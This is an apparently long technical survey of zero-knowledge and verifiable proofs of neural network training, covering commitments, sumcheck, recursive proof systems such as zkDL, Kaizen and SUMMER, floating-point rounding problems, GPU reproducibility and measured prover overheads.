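Sun and colleagues use the Pedersen commitment, a common choice. It relies on a group, usually of points on an elliptic curve, in which raising an element to a power is easy but working out which power someone used is infeasible. With public elements h, g₀ and g₁ and a random number r, the commitment to the row (1, 2) is hʳ × g₀¹ × g₁². Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so the verifier can add hidden tensors (matrices and similar arrays) without opening them.

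A single Pedersen commitment is short, but checking an opening takes time proportional to the number of entries. The Hyrax scheme, which zkDL adopts, arranges the entries in a square and commits to each row separately. For 10 million weights, this gives about 3,200 commitments, and checking an opening takes time proportional to 3,200 rather than 10 million.

Other schemes encode the data with an error-correcting code and build a Merkle tree over the result. Xia and colleagues compared this hash-based approach with the elliptic-curve one on a single transformer block. Hashes cut the proving time from about 14 to 9 seconds and the checking time from about 6 to 2.4 seconds, but increased the proof size from about 0.9 to 6.6 MB. The two versions also used different finite fields, which may explain part of the difference. Large commitments are slow with either approach. Xia and colleagues cite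 a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to and open one polynomial with 268 million coefficients.

The building block that takes the most proving time differs between systems. In that transformer block, sumchecks took 80 to 85% of the proving time, and commitments and openings took at most 5.5%. In ZKTorch, a prover that does not rely on sumcheck, commitments took 56%.

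Commitments hide the matrices, but a plain sumcheck still leaks information about them through the prover's messages. In the first example, the verifier receives 5 + 7k + 2k². This factors into (1 + k)(5 + 2k), so the verifier learns that the entries of the hidden row and column are in the ratios 1 to 2 and 5 to 7, though not which ratio belongs to which. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey, states that sumcheck is not zero-knowledge by itself. The prover can prevent the leak by sending commitments to the coefficients instead of the coefficients themselves, or by masking the coefficients with a random polynomial. Sun and colleagues cite zero-knowledge versions of sumcheck whose overhead becomes negligible for large computations.

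### zkDL: proving many layers and steps at once

Sun and colleagues describe zkDL as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. The network's structure, the optimiser and the learning rate are public, while the data and weights stay hidden.

For ReLU, zkDL uses binary digits instead of a lookup table. The prover commits to every bit of each ReLU input, including a sign bit b, which is 1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise. The constraint b(b − 1) = 0 ensures that b is 0 or 1, and similar constraints cover the other bits. Another constraint ensures that the bits add up to the input when multiplied by the right powers of 2, so the prover cannot lie about the sign. Ignoring rounding, two equations then cover both directions of training:

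- output = (1 − b) × input
- gradient passed back = (1 − b) × gradient received

If the input is 5, b is 0, so the 5 passes forward and the gradient passes back unchanged. If the input is −5, b is 1, and both the output and the gradient passed back become zero. The same bit appears in both equations, which prevents a trainer from treating a neuron as active in the forward pass and inactive in the backward one. The method handles ReLU exactly, but the prover must commit to many bits for every activation. Sun's project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, reports that a lookup argument from the group's later work has superseded this method.

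The extra commitments made a large speed-up possible. In ordinary GKR, the prover works backwards through the layers one by one, because each claim depends on the one before. In zkDL, the commitments fix the values on both sides of every ReLU, so the prover can prove each layer separately. Commitments to the weights before and after each update let it prove each training step separately too. The prover can therefore stack all matrices of the same shape, from every layer and many steps, into one block and run a single sumcheck on it. Stacking N products adds only about log₂ N rounds. The network in the experiments had seven 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrices, so 1,024 steps involve 7,168 forward products of that shape, and stacking them adds 13 rounds.

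Sun and colleagues tested this on a fully connected network with eight hidden layers and about 10 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, in batches of 64. One Nvidia A100 graphics processor produced the proofs. The table gives the average computing resources used per training step.

| Proofs combined | Proving time | Checking time | Commitment size | Proof size |
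|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 s | 46 s | 750 kB | 85 kB |
| All layers of one step | 6.2 s | 6.3 s | 270 kB | 12 kB |
| 16 steps | 0.84 s | 0.84 s | 61 kB | 0.88 kB |
| 1,024 steps | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | 8.7 kB | 0.033 kB |

Stacking reduces proving time mainly by giving the graphics processor more work to do in parallel. The gain stops at about 16 steps, when the processor's memory is full. The commitments and proofs keep shrinking beyond 16 steps.

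Published figures for zkDL vary because different versions of the paper report on different networks. The later version reports less than a second for 10 million weights. Sun's project page gives about one minute per update for a network of this size, which is closer to the 49 seconds without stacking. Sun has since ended the project, partly because the cryptography remained much slower than ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

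With stacking, the total size of the commitments and the time to check them still grow with the length of the run. Even at the lowest rates in the table, a million steps would produce 8.7 GB of commitments and take about 53 hours to check. The prover also has to keep the weights from every step in a stack. For 1,024 steps of this network, they would take up about 40 GB at 32 bits per weight.

### Linking the steps

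Proofs of individual steps establish little about a training run unless they show that each step starts with the weights the previous one produced. Otherwise, a trainer could combine valid steps from several unrelated runs and present them as a single run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the base model unchanged. Each step's proof includes hashes of the training state before and after the step, and the hash after one step must equal the hash before the next. The proof also shows that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the optimiser's internal state changed correctly. The system then combines the step proofs into one certificate for each pass through the data, and combines those certificates into a final proof.

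The tool for combining them is the recursive proof, which also verifies an earlier proof. Suppose a run has three steps, and c₀ to c₃ are commitments to the weights before the first step and after each one:

- Proof 1 shows that step 1 turns the weights in c₀ into those in c₁.
- Proof 2 shows that step 2 turns the weights in c₁ into those in c₂, and that the checking program accepts proof 1.
- Proof 3 shows that step 3 turns the weights in c₂ into those in c₃, and that the checking program accepts proof 2.

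Anyone who checks proof 3 has indirectly checked the whole run, and the trainer can delete the first two proofs. *MicroNova* (Zhao, Setty and Cui) defines this kind of proof for any computation that repeatedly applies one function F. The proof's size and the time to check it don't depend on the number of repetitions. In training, F is one training step, and its starting input is the initial weights.

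In a recursive proof, the prover derives each challenge by hashing all the messages so far, because no verifier is there to send random ones. Most non-interactive proofs also work this way. Changing a message changes the challenge, so the prover cannot choose a false polynomial to suit a challenge known in advance.

Recursion requires a lot of computation because the prover has to write the checking program as constraints, including its hashes and its checks of polynomial commitments. In effect, each step's proof covers a training step plus one run of the checking program. This works well only if checking takes much less computation than the step. In zkDL, checking takes up to 46 seconds per step on a graphics processor, so its design would be a poor starting point.

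The prover can reduce its work by merging claims and leaving the full check until the end, a technique called folding or aggregation. Suppose the prover claims that two committed polynomials, S and T, have the values 4 and 11 at the same point. After both claims are fixed, the prover uses a random challenge ρ to merge them into the single claim that S + ρT has the value 4 + 11ρ at that point. If either original claim is false, the merged claim is false for all but at most one value of ρ. The prover can add the claims from each training step to a running total in this way and open only the final total, which replaces many computationally intensive openings with one.

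### Kaizen: one proof for a run of any length

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that combines sumcheck with recursion. After each iteration (one update on a batch of data), the prover commits to the new weights and produces a GKR-style proof of the iteration. Kaizen then combines this proof with the proof of all earlier iterations, using polynomial commitments that support aggregation to limit the overhead. Every intermediate model therefore has a proof of the whole run up to that point, so the trainer does not have to decide the number of iterations in advance.

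The test network was a version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million weights and a batch size of 16. Proving took 22 minutes per iteration. The proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to check, whether it covered one iteration or a million. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that general-purpose recursive proofs would take 43 times as long and use at least 224 times as much memory.

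Those figures come from the preprint of February 2024. Some later papers give about 15 minutes per iteration, and the difference comes from the version they cite. Liang and colleagues cite the version in the proceedings of a security conference later that year and report somewhat different results:

| Kaizen on VGG-11 | Preprint | Conference version, as Liang and colleagues report it |
|---|---|---|
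| Proving time per iteration | 22 minutes | 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) |
| Separate commitment time | Not given | 218 seconds |
| Proof size | 1.36 MB | 1.63 MB |
| Checking time | 103 ms | 130 ms |

Adding the commitment time to the later proving time gives about 18 minutes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) used the preprint's figure. Its method, in which an auditor repeats the training instead of checking a proof, takes 6 seconds per iteration. It claims to be 220 times faster than Kaizen, which implies 22 minutes for Kaizen. It also points out that Kaizen's VGG-11 is a simplified version. The original has about 133 million weights, and its training would take longer to prove.

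Recursion makes proving slower, but it makes the proof smaller and faster to check. One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 3,125 iterations in batches of 16. At zkDL's best rates, the prover would need about 45 minutes, and the verifier would receive about 26 MB and spend more than nine minutes checking it. At 882 seconds per iteration, Kaizen's prover would need 32 days, but the verifier would still receive one proof of 1.63 MB and check it in 130 milliseconds. Recursion accounts for only part of the difference in proving time. Kaizen's network, VGG-11, is convolutional, so it applies each weight at many positions in the image and does much more arithmetic per weight than zkDL's fully connected network.

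### SUMMER and the state of the field in 2026

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extends recursive proofs to recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, called the hidden state. At each position, it uses the same weights to compute a new state from the old one and the next item. The proof therefore has to show that each state follows from the previous one and that the weights stay the same throughout the sequence. In the backward pass, every position contributes to the gradient of these weights, so the proof also has to cover the sum of the contributions.

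SUMMER proves the matrix arithmetic with sumcheck. It uses LogUp for softmax and for tanh, an S-shaped function common in recurrent networks. Li and Fan describe this as the first use of LogUp in a proof of training. Merkle trees combine the commitments and proofs from successive steps, so the size of the final proof does not depend on the number of steps.

On a text-processing network with 12 million weights, SUMMER took 70.1 seconds to prove each iteration. The proof was 165 kB and took 20 milliseconds to check. SUMMER was 8.5 times as fast as the general recursive approach that Li and Fan used as a baseline, which implies that the baseline took about 10 minutes per iteration. SUMMER's proving time is less than a twelfth of Kaizen's 882 seconds, and its proof is about a tenth of the size. The networks are too different for the proving times to measure progress in the proof method alone.

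SUMMER appeared at a security conference in 2026, after a 2025 preprint. Nobody appears to have produced a comparable proof of full training for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues listed representative systems for proving AI computations, and the two that prove training steps on language models cover only LoRA fine-tuning. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues reached transformers of up to 13 billion weights by leaving out the backward pass and the optimiser, so their proof covers a forward evaluation of a finished model but not its training.

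## Fixed-point proofs and floating-point training

The proof systems described so far do exact arithmetic in a finite field. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train large models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result. A proof therefore usually covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs ran, and the two computations can produce different weights.

### Why an honest result fails an exact check

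A floating-point number has a sign, a limited number of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Large models typically store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three decimal digits of precision, and sum products in FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven.

Because of the rounding, a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

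- If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again.
- If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8. Adding the 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In FP32, adding them in two different orders gives totals that differ only in the last bit, by about 0.000002. One total lies exactly halfway between two neighbouring values of a 16-bit format, and the other lies just above it. Rounding to 16 bits therefore gives 23.375 and 23.391, a gap about 8,000 times larger.

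Such differences break the algebraic shortcuts that make proofs practical. The simplest is Freivalds' test for a matrix product C = AB. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether A(Br) = Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about n² multiplications instead of n³, and in a finite field a wrong C passes with probability at most 1 divided by the size of the field.

Now let A be the single row (1, 1), and let B have the rows (100, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). The three-digit processor computes C = (100, 0.4). If r is (1, 1), then Cr is 100.4, which rounds to 100. But Br is (100, 0.8), so A(Br) is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The test rejects the result even though the processor followed its rules. Exact arithmetic in the test would not help, because C already contains a rounding error, so A(Br) would be 100.8 and Cr would be 100.4.

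Sumcheck fails for the same reason. The verifier cannot ignore small differences, because "small" has no meaning in a finite field. Modulo 7, for instance, one third is 5. Multiplying a rounding error by a random challenge can produce any element of the field.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the mismatch acceptable for proofs about a model's outputs but not for proofs of training, because those proofs are meant to show which operations the GPUs performed. If Train in the relation M = Train(D; r) uses fixed-point arithmetic and the trainer commits to weights from an ordinary GPU run, the relation is generally false, even for an honest trainer.

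### Training in fixed point

A trainer can avoid the mismatch by training with the same arithmetic as the proof and releasing the resulting model. Fixed-point arithmetic represents each value as a whole number of equal steps. With 8-bit integers and a largest value of 12.7, the step is 12.7 / 127 = 0.1, so 3.14 becomes 31 steps, or 3.1.

Training is sensitive to the size of the fixed-point step because many updates are tiny. In the one-weight model, the first update moved the weight from 2 to 2.18. With a step of 0.5, the new weight would round back to 2, and the model would never learn. The random rounding that Garg and colleagues used for logistic regression reduces this problem, because small updates sometimes round up and are right on average.

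The trainer also has to choose the steps in advance. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) says that almost no proof system can efficiently handle rules that change with the data. A floating-point number's exponent can change as gradients shrink or grow during a run, but a fixed-point format needs a range that suits the whole run.

Yoon and colleagues made the first systematic study of how proof-friendly integers affect the quality of language models. They tested nine models, the largest with 30 billion weights, but only measured the effect on inference, not training. Coarse activations reduced accuracy much more than coarse weights did. In several large models, most of the loss came from one lookup table, the inverse square root used in normalisation, and a finer table for that function alone recovered nearly all of it. Using fewer bits did not shorten proving time in proportion,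 so very coarse numbers may not be worth the loss of accuracy. Training in fixed point could reduce quality more, because each rounding error also affects all later updates.

Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, can already train with integers by multiplying 8-bit integers and adding the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so Freivalds' test would work directly on the GPU's results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues noted in June 2026 that no frontier model used this format for all of its pretraining.

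### Accepting a bounded error

Another approach is to move the proof from a finite field to the real or complex numbers, where the verifier can accept nearly equal values. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) does this for sumcheck. The prover sends the same kinds of polynomials as in standard sumcheck, but every check allows a difference of up to δ.

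This tolerance makes cheating easier. In the earlier sumcheck example, the true polynomial was g(k) = 5 + 7k + 2k², and the prover falsely claimed that g(0) + g(1) was 20 instead of 19. Suppose the prover sends 5.5 + 5k + 4k², which adds up to 20 and differs from g by 2(k − ½)². In a finite field, the two polynomials agree at only one point. With real challenges between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.02, the verifier accepts whenever k is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is 20% of the time. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller only reduces this to 2%.

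A cheater can also shrink the error a little in each round until it falls below δ. Bitan and colleagues bound the effect of both tricks. Suppose the sum has v variables, the polynomial has degree at most d in each, the verifier draws its challenges from a set S, and the prover's claim is wrong by more than Δ. Then the verifier accepts with probability at most

vd/|S| + 2ᵛ × ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c).

The first term is the error of ordinary sumcheck. The second comes from the tolerance and is small only when Δ is much larger than δ. The constant c is about 3d for real numbers and about 2d for complex numbers, so the complex version is stronger. An honest prover always passes if δ is large enough to cover the rounding on both sides.

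The theorem leaves a wide gap between the error an honest prover may make, δ, and the error the verifier can reliably detect, Δ. For a product of two vectors with about a billion entries each, Δ must be 2¹¹¹ times δ to reduce a cheater's chance of escaping detection to one half. Reducing that chance below 1 in 2³⁰ requires a ratio of 2²²⁷. An FP32 number has only 24 significant bits, so the prover would have to recompute the GPU's sums at much higher precision.

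Non-interactive proofs are even more vulnerable, because a cheater can keep changing a message until its hash gives a helpful challenge. If ε is the cheater's chance of success in a live exchange of r rounds, the chance of making enough progress in one round is roughly ε^(2/r) over the complex numbers. For 30 rounds and ε = 2⁻³⁰, that is about 1 in 4 per attempt. Practical use would also require a polynomial commitment that stays sound under approximation, an extension from single sums to whole circuits, and an implementation. Bitan and colleagues left all three to future work.

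In November 2026, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, supplied the extension to circuits. They consider a circuit C made of layers of additions and multiplications, and a claimed output y for the input x. For any Δ > 0 and any ε between 0 and 1, they show that there is a smaller threshold Δ₀ such that:

- if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, the verifier always accepts an honest prover
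- if |y − C(x)| > Δ, the verifier accepts any prover with probability at most ε

The theorem guarantees nothing between the thresholds. Like GKR, the protocol works backwards through the layers. It keeps every challenge on the unit circle in the complex plane, where the error bounds hold. Das and colleagues also give a zero-knowledge version.

These results are asymptotic, so they show how the work grows but give no proving times for a neural network. The number of extra bits that suffices for the proof grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. This is awkward for training because each step starts from the previous step's weights, which makes a complete run an extremely deep circuit. Functions such as softmax would also have to be approximated with additions and multiplications.

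Checking each layer separately with its own tolerance would avoid the growing precision, but it isn't safe in general. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that any network can be rewritten as one that computes the same function but lets an adversary steer the final output. By choosing errors in individual layers that are no larger than the tolerance, the adversary can produce any output within a set range.

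### Writing the rounding rules as constraints

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove exactly what the GPU computed, including its rounding. The proof system still works in a finite field, but it represents the sign, exponent and mantissa of each floating-point number as separate integers. To check that 1.5 × 2³ times 1.25 × 2¹ equals 1.875 × 2⁴, the constraints multiply the mantissas and add the exponents. Adding the product to a running total takes more work because the constraints must line up the two exponents, add the mantissas and confirm that the GPU rounded the result correctly.

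The proposal estimates 30 to 50 constraints for the multiplication and 40 to 60 for the addition, or about 90 for the two together (a multiply-accumulate). The total could range from 50 to 150 depending on the implementation. Non-linear functions of a single BF16 number need fewer constraints, about 15, because they can be looked up in a table whose 65,536 rows cover every possible input.

The main drawback is losing sumcheck as a shortcut for matrix products. One product in Llama 3.1 405B multiplies a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. Checking every multiplication would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. With exact arithmetic, the work of sumcheck would grow only with the number of entries in the two matrices and their product, about 335 million. For running language models, Yoon and colleagues report that proofs take more than 1,200 times as long when they simulate floating-point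 arithmetic as when they use integers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore apply their constraints only to randomly chosen entries. They suggest that approximate sumcheck might provide a new shortcut, which could reduce the computation their proofs require by a factor of 10 to 100.

The constraints also have to match the hardware. GPU models differ in the order they add products, how they round and how they treat extremely small numbers, so each GPU model currently needs its own hand-built set of constraints. As of June 2026, nobody had proved the backward pass of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The proposal's first target is a million-weight transformer whose proved gradients match the GPU's bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest step in their plan, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

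### Proving an integer copy

Many proof systems for language models leave the original model in floating point and prove the behaviour of a separate integer copy. Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next* that a company selling access to a model may therefore be unable to prove an answer it generated honestly. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, a tiny rounding difference can make the original choose one and the copy choose the other, after which their answers diverge.

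Whether the company can prove an answer depends on the model's hidden activations, so every success or failure also leaks information about them. Song shows that any failure rate above zero breaks the zero-knowledge property, because a customer who sends enough queries can distinguish the real system from a simulator that lacks the hidden values.

An integer copy of a training run could also drift further from the original with every update. The proof would then establish the history of the copy rather than of the model customers use. The trainer could restart the copy from the GPU's weights at each step and prove that the two results stayed close. But a dishonest trainer might then exploit the permitted difference at every step, much as in Zamir's example.

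FlashProve-Next, which proves a model's answers rather than its training, has no integer copy. The company commits in advance to a limit on the rounding error of each type of operation. For randomly chosen operations, the proof recomputes the result from the GPU's recorded inputs and shows that the GPU's output differs from it by no more than the limit. Errors do not accumulate across checks, because each check starts from recorded values. In tests on five models, the limits wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic and none of 1.96 million rows of other operations.

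These limits also leave room for cheating, because a company could skip the parts of the attention calculation that barely affect the result. On a model with 4 billion weights and inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song estimates that a perfectly informed cheater could save 34 to 55% of the computation this way, or 19 to 37% if the proof also checks one more intermediate value. The default settings also tolerate answers in which operations making up just under half of the total compute break the limits. Stricter settings require more samples and longer proofs.

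### Making a training step repeatable

Large training runs produce too many intermediate values to store, so the trainer has to rerun a floating-point step to prove it afterwards. The rerun must produce exactly the same bits, or the hashes will not match. An auditor who checks a run by repeating it also has to reproduce the same bits.

GPUs do not normally guarantee the order in which they add numbers. They divide a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order of the additions can depend on which thread finishes first and on delays in reading memory. GPU models also differ in their number of computing units and their memory layout, so they split the same sum differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* reports final accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7% for an image classifier trained on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, the same seed and the software's deterministic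 settings switched on.

The paper's remedy is to compute at higher precision than the model needs and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences. Two GPUs still occasionally get results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as in the example with 23.375 and 23.391, so the trainer records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights when training a network of 23 million weights and when fine-tuning one of 117 million.

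A run is easier to repeat exactly on the same type of GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fixed the order of additions in each operation and measured the slowdown for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs.

| Sequence length | Ordinary step | Repeatable step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
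| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Almost all of the slowdown came from the backward pass through attention, which takes 23 to 82% longer when the order is fixed. The slowdown grows with sequence length, so training on longer texts could slow by more than 8.2%.

The test split the weights and data among the GPUs in a way that made communication easy to repeat. Frontier runs usually add tensor parallelism, which divides individual matrix products among the GPUs in one server. The GPUs must then add their partial results in every layer. On Nvidia's fast internal links, this addition was not repeatable for messages above 128 MB. The two repeatable settings reduced communication speed by 64% and 89%.

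The effect on a whole training step is unclear. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the faster setting could add 6 to 10%, but expect much of the delay to disappear because GPUs can communicate and compute at the same time. They have not tested this in a full run. They propose custom software that always adds the partial results in the same order, which they think could run at normal speed.

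Hardware faults can change the result of a training run even when the software is perfectly repeatable. At large data centres, a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error roughly once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at about 10 million GPU-hours, would contain roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors. An honest trainer who repeated an affected step would get a different result, and a dishonest one could blame a deliberate change on a fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing faults from deliberate changes as an open problem.

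## What proving costs, and what a frontier run would cost

Researchers usually express proving time as prover overhead, which is the time needed to produce the proof divided by the time needed to run the computation without one. With an overhead of 1,000, a step that runs in one second takes about 17 minutes to prove on the same hardware.

The largest models whose training steps anyone has proved are language models with up to 13 billion weights, and those proofs cover only LoRA fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA*, which Liao, Wang and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes such a system. Proving the answers of a finished model is easier and has been done for much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion weights. The table compares both systems with those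 from earlier sections and with zkLLM, a 2024 system that proves a single forward pass. Dashes mark missing figures.

| System | What it proves | Weights | Hardware | Proving time | Checking time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, one pass over 262,144 records | 1,024 | One processor thread | 4,208 s | 27 s | 4,200 |
| zkDL | One training step on 64 images | 10 million | One A100 | 0.86 s | 0.19 s | – |
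| Kaizen | A whole run, 16 images per step | 10 million | – | 882 s per step | 0.13 s for the run | – |
| SUMMER | A whole run | 12 million | – | 70 s per step | 0.02 s for the run | – |
| VeriLoRA, developers' figures | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion | One A100 | 122–249 s | 1.9–3.7 s | About 1,000 |
| VeriLoRA, remeasured | One LoRA step on 64–2,048 tokens | 7 billion | One A100 | 38–253 s | 12–40 s | 5,000–11,100 |
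| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | A LoRA run, 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 2–4 GPUs | 17–31 s per step | Under 0.2 s for the run | – |
| zkLLM | One forward pass on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | One A100 | 803 s | – | – |
| FlashProve | One answer of up to 1,024 tokens | 400 billion | One H100 | 9 s | 17 s | 72–94 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Xia and colleagues warn that published figures come from different hardware, security levels, finite fields, number formats and input lengths. The size of a step also varies, from one text in VeriLoRA to 64 small images in zkDL. The times for Kaizen and SUMMER include linking each step to all the earlier ones, which VeriLoRA leaves out. FlashProve's 9 seconds is the average per answer in a batch of 24, which takes nearly four minutes to prove.

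Proving times can differ considerably even for the same system. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model, proving one layer took 47.8 seconds, or about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. The system's developers had reported 13 minutes for a model nearly twice as large.

### What a LoRA proof covers

LoRA trains its small matrices in pairs, B and A, and the layer uses W + BA in place of the frozen weight matrix W. In Llama 2 7B, a typical W is 4,096 × 4,096. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

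VeriLoRA adapts one matrix per layer, the value projection, which determines what information each token passes to the others during attention. The proof for a step covers the forward pass through every layer, the backward pass that gives the gradients of the added matrices A and B, and the update of both by plain gradient descent rather than AdamW. The base weights, A, B and the data stay hidden. The protocol produces separate proofs for each step and does not prove how the trainer picked each batch from the dataset.

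Freezing the base model lets the prover commit to it only once. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, this commitment took from 156 seconds for the smallest model to 554 seconds for the largest, longer than it took to prove a training step. A trainer who changed every weight would need new commitments after each update. The proof also leaves out the frozen matrices' gradients and updates, and proving the remaining updates took at most about 0.2 seconds.

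The forward pass still uses the frozen weights, and the backward pass still carries gradients through them. These two passes account for almost all of the 122 to 249 seconds per step. At the 253 seconds that Xia and colleagues measured for 2,048 tokens, proving 1,000 steps on a 7-billion-weight model would take one A100 nearly three days. The verifier would then spend about 11 hours checking the separate proofs.

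*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much shorter proving times, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, even though its proofs cover AdamW. Its final certificate is 4 to 6 MB. The approximations needed for the proof raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3%. Xia and colleagues could find no model size for these timings, so the timings are of little use for estimating overhead.

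### How much slower than the plain step

Liao and colleagues put VeriLoRA's overhead at "approximately three orders of magnitude", or about 1,000 times, but their measurements give a lower figure. For the 3-billion-weight model, proving a step took 121.93 seconds, 137 times as long as the 0.89 seconds for the plain step. Counting the one-off commitment as part of a single step would raise the ratio to 312.

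Xia and colleagues found a much higher overhead when they ran VeriLoRA on the 7-billion-weight model. The overhead was 5,000 for a text of 64 tokens, 9,000 for 512 tokens and 11,100 for 2,048 tokens. The two papers share a corresponding author, Taotao Wang, so the test was not fully independent.

The proving times are similar, so the disagreement comes mostly from the time for a plain step. An overhead of 11,100 times on a 253-second proof implies a plain step of 0.023 seconds, whereas Liao and colleagues measured 1.12 seconds for this model. The shorter time is implausible for a complete step because the forward pass alone needs about 2.9 × 10¹³ operations for 2,048 tokens, which would take an A100 at least 0.09 seconds at its peak speed. The baseline used to calculate the 11,100 figure probably covers only part of the model, perhaps a single layer.

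Dividing 253 by 1.12 instead gives an overhead of about 230. That may be too low, because training on one text at a time uses a GPU inefficiently. At 40% of peak speed, which large training runs commonly reach, the forward and backward passes would take about 0.46 seconds and the overhead would be about 550. An overhead of several hundred seems more likely for this step than one above 10,000. The developers' figure of 1,000 is within a factor of two of 550.

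The checking times also differ widely. Liao and colleagues report 2.2 seconds for the 7-billion-weight model, while Xia and colleagues measured 12 to 40 seconds, depending on text length.

### Where the proving time goes

Part of the overhead comes from the arithmetic. AI chips get their speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Multiplying two 256-bit field elements takes many smaller integer operations. Most GPU provers run these operations on the chip's ordinary integer circuits and leave the tensor cores idle.

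To find out which parts of a proof take longest, Xia and colleagues timed six provers and sorted the work into eight categories. For VeriLoRA on the 7-billion-weight model, the balance shifted with the length of the text:

| | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total proving time | 38.0 s | 253 s |
| Opening commitments to the weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening commitments to intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
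| Openings as a share of the total | 47% | 26% |
| Generating the witness, as a share of the total | 4% | 16% |

Lookups took another 27 to 39% of the time. Opening the weights takes the same time for any text because the weights do not change. But the witness contains values for every token and a grid of attention scores that grows with the square of the text's length.

Other systems have different bottlenecks. In zkLLM, openings took the most time at 1,024 tokens (36%), but witness generation took 44% at 2,048 tokens. As described earlier, sumchecks took the most time in one of the other provers and commitments in another. The slowest step depends on the proof system, the model and the input length, so measurements of one prover are a poor guide to improving another.

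This also limits how much speeding up one operation can help. If openings in the 64-token VeriLoRA step took no time, the whole proof would be only 1.9 times as fast, and lookups would take more than half of the remaining time. Xia and colleagues cite Chimera, a GPU prover that made sumcheck almost 8 times as fast but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast.

The operations also have different bottlenecks. On an A100, how fast the processor could issue integer instructions limited sumcheck, threads waiting for one another held up lookups, and memory speed limited the error-correcting codes used in hash-based commitments. Faster memory would therefore speed up the codes but do little for lookups.

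Xia and colleagues tried to speed up zkLLM with four software changes. Keeping the prover program running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate values in GPU memory saved 1.3. But a supposedly faster method for elliptic-curve arithmetic added 1.3 seconds, and a new way of generating the witness added 2.2. Together, the changes reduced the total from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. The code they tested also had a security gap, because a proof still passed after someone altered the model's weights. Closing the gap might make the prover slower.

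### Memory as the first hard limit

A proof that does not fit in memory cannot run, however much time it is given. The VeriLoRA prover allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total during one step on a 7-billion-weight model. It fits on a single 80 GB card only because it processes one layer at a time and reuses the memory.

Longer texts and larger models use up this margin. With 2,048 tokens, the 7-billion-weight model peaked at 39.9 GB, nearly filling a 40 GB A100. The 13-billion-weight model peaked at 56.2 GB, so it needed the 80 GB card, where the step took 327 seconds. Memory capacity was a tighter limit than memory speed, since moving data between memories never took more than 8% of the proving time in any test that measured it.

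The server's main memory can run out too. On a model with just 270 million weights, DeepProve, a system for proving a model's answers, needed 60 GB of main memory for a 64-token text and 260 GB for 1,024 tokens. Its version for 7 billion weights failed in every configuration that Xia and colleagues tried.

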